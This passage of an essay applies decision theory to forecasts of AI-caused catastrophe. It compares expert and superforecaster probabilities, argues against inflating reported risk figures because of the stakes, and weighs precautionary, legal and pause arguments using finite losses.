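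Someone who doubts that utility is bounded will also find it hard to keep her own utility bounded. Suppose she has some credence in a theory with unbounded utility, treats uncertainty about theories like any other uncertainty, and always follows the theories when they agree. Beckstead and Thomas show that her own utility must then be a weighted sum of the theories' utilities, with positive weights. The sum is unbounded if any of them is, so she is a fanatic. She can avoid this by acting only on the theory she finds most credible, but then she ignores the others completely.

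### What evidence is worth

Evidence is useful for a decision only if it could change the choice. Suppose a town faces a 1 percent chance of a loss and is deciding whether to spend $10 million on a precaution. It can first buy a test that never gives a false alarm but misses one in 1,000 losses. If the test gives an all-clear, the probability of a loss falls to about one in 99,000.

| Possible loss L | Threshold C/L | Choice after an all-clear | Most the test is worth |
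|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1 in 1,000 | Skip the precaution | $9.8 million |
| $100 billion | 1 in 10,000 | Skip the precaution | $8.9 million |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 100,000 | Pay anyway | Nothing |
| Infinite | 0 | Pay anyway | Nothing |

At $1 trillion, the town would pay for the precaution even after an all-clear that made the loss about a thousand times less likely, so it has no reason to buy the test. Better evidence could still reverse the decision as long as L is finite, but it would have to cut the odds of the loss by a factor of about pL/C, which is 1,000 here. Each further thousandfold increase in L requires only three more independent pieces of evidence that each cut the odds tenfold.

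If the loss is infinite, no amount of such evidence would change the choice, short of proof that the loss is impossible. A test that never missed would be worth $9.9 million at every L in the table, including infinity. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a distant civilization that could spend its resources on a utopia or on research into achieving something infinitely good. If its members cared about infinite value above all else, they would probably keep choosing the research even as they grew more certain that it would fail.

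Evidence about which precaution works better, by contrast, becomes more valuable as the stakes rise. Suppose two barriers cost the same, and one would cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent and the other only to 0.5 percent, but the town can't tell which is which. Choosing at random leaves an average risk of 0.3 percent, so a study that identified the better barrier would be worth 0.2 percent of L. That is $20 million for a loss of $10 billion and $2 billion for a loss of $1 trillion.

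## What follows for precautionary arguments about AI?

People who argue for caution about AI may be claiming that an AI catastrophe is likely, that it is unlikely but bad enough that society should guard against it anyway, or that the stakes are so high that forecasters should report a higher probability than they believe. Degenerate forecasts are a strong objection to raising the reported probability. They don't affect the evidence that a catastrophe is likely, and they weaken the case for guarding against an unlikely one only if that case treats the loss as unbounded.

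### How likely forecasters think a catastrophe is

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts, tried to persuade one another and revised their forecasts over several months. In a summary written with the institute, Hadshar reports that the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction (a population below 5,000) by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with a record of accurate forecasts on mostly short-range political and economic questions, gave 0.38 percent.

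The forecasts closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A follow-up survey suggests that the groups disagreed mainly about what powerful AI would do, rather than how soon it would arrive. Even when participants assumed that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070, the experts' median was 6 percent and the superforecasters' was 1 percent.

Newer estimates vary even more. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics at 0.12 percent. In May and June 2026 the institute asked a panel of experts about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of people within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave this a 2 percent chance by 2100 if AI progress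 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. Both figures are below the 12 percent that the tournament's AI experts gave the same outcome in 2022, though the panels were different.

Estimates also depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the audience at a Harvard event with AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The researchers' estimates of the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, while the audience's mean before the event was 50.5 percent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates by well-known individuals, from 10–20 percent for the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to 99.9 percent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, though different people mean different things by "doom".

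In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent, according to a BBC report relayed in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that the number sounds scientific but has no data behind it. She also restates "within the next decade" as "by 2030", which makes his claim much stronger.

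In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue against using such numbers. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and an astronomer can estimate the risk of a large asteroid from physics and the record of small ones. For extinction by AI, they argue, there are no comparable past events and no reliable theory, so forecasters can only guess. They recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. One reader replied that, if the numbers are that unreliable, policies should also do some good if the risk is high. The reply is fair, because the lack of data is no more a reason to believe 0.01 percent than 10 percent.

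### Raising the reported probability

If the tournament's forecasters had reported the figures that minimize LINEX loss instead of their probabilities, their eightfold disagreement would have looked much smaller. Someone who thinks that completely missing an extinction is a billion times as bad as a complete false alarm would set the steepness *a* to about 24. The experts' 3 percent would then become 85 percent, and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent would become 77 percent. At *a* = 1,000, the figures would be 99.65 and 99.44 percent, a difference of about 0.2 percentage points.

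| Forecasters | Outcome | Probability | Figure at a = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics in the follow-up | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 0.9933 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.9944 |
| Experts, 2026, slow progress | Over 10% of people die, by 2100 | 2% | 0.9961 |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.9965 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% | 0.9970 |
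| Experts, 2026, rapid progress | Over 10% of people die, by 2100 | 10% | 0.9977 |
| Concerned group in the follow-up | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.9984 |

The highest probability in the table is about 170 times the lowest, yet every figure in the last column is between 0.993 and 0.999.

The 2026 experts think that rapid progress makes a catastrophe five times as likely as slow progress does, which is a reason to consider slowing AI down. A policy wouldn't necessarily reduce the risk by the full 8 percentage points, since a world where AI progress happens to be slow may differ in other ways from one where governments slow it, but 8 points is a useful starting estimate. A government that saw only 0.9961 and 0.9977 wouldn't have that estimate, and would probably conclude that the speed of progress hardly matters.

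An extreme penalty for underprediction would also hide the differences between dangers. The tournament's superforecasters gave AI a 0.38 percent chance of causing extinction by 2100, nuclear weapons 0.074 percent, and causes that don't involve people, such as asteroids, 0.0043 percent. At a = 1,000, the forecasts for all three would round to 0.99, so nobody could use them to divide a budget.

Raising the figure to account for the stakes also leads to counting them twice. If a government takes 0.9944 for a probability and multiplies it by the loss from extinction, it will value a precaution at about 260 times what the superforecasters' real probability supports. An engineer would make the same mistake by adding a safety margin to a flood forecast that already includes one.

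These published estimates don't show that any of the named forecasters raises a probability because of the stakes. Hubinger presented his figure as a belief, writing "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that many estimates are too high, but for other reasons. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting, and a high estimate has become a sign of commitment among people who work on AI safety. These factors would bias what people believe or who answers, so estimates could be too high even if every forecaster reported her beliefs exactly.

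Narayanan and Kapoor come closer to deliberate inflation in an argument about the logarithmic score, which imposes an infinite penalty on a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens. They conclude that a forecaster who is unsure of the right probability should report the higher end of her range. But suppose she thinks 0.01 percent and 10 percent are equally likely to be right. Her best report under this score is the average, about 5 percent, as they acknowledge in a footnote. That is half the top of her range and about 500 times the bottom, but it isn't inflated, because 5 percent is her probability that the event will happen. Reporting 10 percent would worsen her expected score.

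They are right that inflation would be hard to detect. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never reports less than 1 percent. Telling them apart with 95 percent confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion under squared error. Those numbers assume that the two forecast different events. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events with a probability below 1 percent, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under either score, which is still far more than anyone will answer. A forecaster who raised only her figures for extinction would not stand out quickly, unlike one who used a = 1,000 for everything and so reported nearly 1 for every ordinary event too.

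For the same reason, people who sincerely believe the risk is high have the most to lose if inflating forecasts becomes accepted practice. Readers could then not tell a sincere 99.9 percent, like the figure attributed to Yampolskiy, from a 37 percent belief reported at a = 1,000.

### Caution at a low probability

The philosopher Richard Chappell argues for precautions against AI without inflating the probability of disaster, which he thinks doesn't have to be high to justify them. In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, he says that nothing in principle prevents people from building artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, and that a reasonable person should allow at least a 1 percent chance that it arrives within five years. He argues that we can't be confident humanity would long survive it, and that even if AI improved without sudden jumps,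 people might gradually lose control of their institutions to it. He concludes that society shouldn't neglect a credible near-term risk of that kind and should urgently investigate it and take precautions, though he doesn't specify which ones.

The precautionary argument doesn't depend on an unbounded loss. If "can't be confident" means, say, a 10 percent chance that humanity wouldn't survive, Chappell's premises imply a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe. If λ, the rate at which society trades consumption for safety, is 100, removing an immediate risk of that size is worth up to 9 percent of a year's consumption under Weitzman's formula. The economist Charles Jones has also used finite values of life to ask how much society should spend on reducing AI risk.

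With finite stakes, the disagreement between the tournament's two groups affects the decision. Suppose a precaution would remove a tenth of the risk. At λ = 100, it would be worth up to 24 percent of a year's consumption at the experts' probability of 3 percent, but 3.7 percent at the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. If it cost 10 percent, it would be justified only at the experts' probability. If the loss were infinite, either probability would justify it at any cost. Chappell's call for investigation also makes more sense with finite stakes, because findings about the size of the risk could then change the decision.

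A commenter on Chappell's post rejects the 1 percent figure because the probability that superintelligence arrives in any given decade is far lower, and because the commenter thinks current AI is not on the way there. Chappell answers that a decade of extraordinary progress, in which some experts expect superintelligence, is not a typical decade. His answer is stronger now that 1,171 employees of leading AI companies have written, in the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

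The same commenter also says that many people already work on AI risk, and that nobody can study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist yet. If the commenter is right, more research would remove very little of the risk and would be a poor investment even at 3 percent.

### Is this Pascal's mugging?

Narayanan and Kapoor compare some of the reasoning about AI risk to Pascal's wager. They write that if extinction is unfathomably bad because it prevents every future life, existential risk should always be everyone's top priority, however small the probability.

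The usual reply is that the estimated probabilities are not tiny. Bostrom's Pascal gave the mugger one chance in 10 quadrillion of keeping his word, and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent is 38 trillion times larger. People can worry about a risk of one in 260 without accepting fanaticism, and they insure their houses against smaller risks. A commenter on Chappell's post reaches a similar figure with a rough calculation. The commenter spreads a 25 percent chance of human-level AI within a century evenly across the decades, which gives 2.5 percent per decade, then divides by five to be cautious about the next decade, which gives 0.5 percent. That is the chance of building such AI, so the chance that it causes a catastrophe would be lower.

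But the reply works only for someone whose case for precaution depends on the probability. If the loss is unbounded, the argument for precaution holds at one in 10 quadrillion just as it does at 3 percent, so pointing to the 3 percent adds nothing. One way to check whether the probability matters to someone is to ask how low it would have to be for them to drop a given precaution. If they name a number, however low, they are weighing a finite loss, but if they say that no positive probability is low enough, they are making the argument that Narayanan and Kapoor object to, even if they believe the risk is high.

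### What delay would cost

The calculation also includes what people lose if advanced AI arrives later, which critics of regulation emphasize. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who contrasts "the certainty of substantial benefits" with a danger on which experts disagree, and would postpone regulation until regulators know more. But a certain benefit can be smaller than an uncertain loss. If the probability of extinction is 0.38 percent, the expected number of deaths from it is about 30 million.

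About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, for example, that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of these deaths and that a pause would delay it by one year. Then 6 million more people would die because of the pause. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so the pause saves lives on balance if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points.

| Probability of extinction without a pause | Share of the risk that a one-year pause must remove, if AI would prevent a tenth of deaths | The same, if AI would prevent half of deaths |
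|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (one reading of Chappell's premises) | 75% | More than all of it |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 20% | 99% |
| 3% (AI experts) | 2.5% | 12.5% |

The example leaves out future generations, which would strengthen the case for a pause, and all benefits of AI other than longer lives, which would weaken it. Even so, whether a pause is worthwhile depends heavily on the probability. At the experts' 3 percent, even a fairly ineffective pause would be worthwhile. On the assumptions used here for Chappell's premises, a pause would have to be remarkably effective, and precautions with smaller downsides look much better. Someone who mistook the superforecasters' raised figure of 0.9944 for a probability would accept a pause that removed less than a thousandth of the risk.

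The loss from delay is also a problem for anyone who wants to raise the reported probability. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who would restrict AI, because a government that acts on an overestimate limits people's freedom without good reason. Some people might go further and regard the loss of AI's benefits as the real disaster. A forecaster who therefore put the exponential penalty on overprediction would report a 3 percent belief as 0.00003 at a = 1,000. Another forecaster with the same belief who put the penalty on underprediction would report 0.9965. If both errors carried exponential penalties, the reported probability would approach one half.

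Cass Sunstein describes a similar problem for decisions in *Laws of Fear*, which Druzin and colleagues quote. He warns that the precautionary principle threatens to be "paralyzing, forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". Slowing AI development might let a hostile country build superintelligence first, and speeding it up might cause people to lose control of it, so a rule against any action that could end in disaster forbids both. With finite estimates, a government can avoid this paralysis by comparing the probabilities and sizes of the two disasters, even if only roughly.

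### A legal duty to take precautions

Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a duty under international law to regulate AI because of the extinction risk. They start from the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which bars states from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They trace its spread from environmental law to public health and new technologies, then connect it to the right to life, which obliges states to protect people from private companies as well as from officials. They also recall that small island states argued "The proof, we fear, will kill us" about climate change in 1991.

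The precautionary principle's demands are disputed. On a weak reading, it only permits states to restrict trade or industry before the science is settled, while on a stronger one, it requires them to act. The strongest reading gives developers the burden of proving that a product is safe before they sell it. Druzin and colleagues favour this reading for AI but concede that it lacks sufficient international support, citing a 2010 judgment in which the International Court of Justice declined to read a treaty as shifting the burden of proof in this way.

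Their argument depends little on how probable extinction is. They don't claim that it is likely, only that experts generally agree that the risk is not zero. A duty that any non-zero risk could trigger would work like a degenerate forecast, since only proof that extinction is impossible would end the duty. The cases they cite set a less extreme standard. For example, an international tribunal required "plausible indications of potential risks", and new evidence could make a danger implausible without ruling it out.

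Elsewhere they leave out the probability of the threat. To decide whether developing AI is proportionate to its goals, they consider the scenario in which the threat has come true, and conclude that no goal could justify extinction. That is surely correct about the scenario, but it is a poor test of the decision to develop AI, because a particle collider with any chance of destroying the Earth, however small, would also fail it.

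They also argue that the principle requires governments to look for cost-effective measures, meaning the cheapest way to reach a goal, without weighing the goal itself against its costs. If the goal is to remove every trace of extinction risk, the cheapest way could still cost almost everything, as it could for the town that faced an infinite loss. But they ask states only to assess the danger, regulate with due care and cooperate with one another. Moderate estimates of the probability and the loss would be enough to justify that.

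Sunstein makes an exception for catastrophes. His Anti-Catastrophe Principle allows a large margin of safety when people face a potentially catastrophic risk and can't assign probabilities to it, provided that regulators choose the least costly means. Narayanan and Kapoor use the unreliability of the probabilities to argue against restricting AI, but under Sunstein's principle that unreliability is a condition for taking precautions. Someone who trusts the tournament's numbers has less need for a special principle and can compare costs and benefits directly.

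### Calls to slow down or stop

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that halting the race to superintelligence would take coordination among all relevant companies and governments. It cites the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who in 2023 put the probability of catastrophe at 20 percent, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has given 10 to 25 percent for something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". This case for drastic action rests on high probabilities, so challenging it means disputing those probabilities, the downsides of a halt or the chance that a halt would work, and the mathematics of degenerate forecasts doesn't help with any of these.

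*Pacing the Frontier* asks for less, namely that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development, so that society has the option of taking more time. Developing the tools should require giving up far less than using them would, so a much lower probability of catastrophe would justify it. The option is also more valuable if evidence can still change people's minds, because governments could then slow AI down only if the danger turned out to be serious.

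By the autumn of 2026, Amodei had called for a more moderate pace of AI development, but President Trump had rejected a slowdown, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). In the five polls Hendrix compares, between 55 and 77 percent of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. In another survey, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

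These answers are recommendations, and one can't work out a probability of catastrophe from them. A researcher might favour slowing down because she thinks extinction is likely, because she thinks a 1 percent chance is too high, or because she is worried about jobs. The 2022 tournament asked about probabilities and priorities separately, so participants could say that AI deserved more money without raising their forecasts of extinction. Both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks, even though the superforecasters put the chance of extinction by AI at 0.38 percent.

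Some forecasts about AI will be easier to check than forecasts of extinction. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62 percent and the median superforecaster at 70 percent. Both groups thought that if such an event happened, there was an even chance it would happen by 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasts of AI's measurable effects can be useful, because success on some of them is evidence about the rest. A good record would be weaker evidence about forecasts of extinction, but a government could use it to decide whose warnings about smaller disasters to take seriously.
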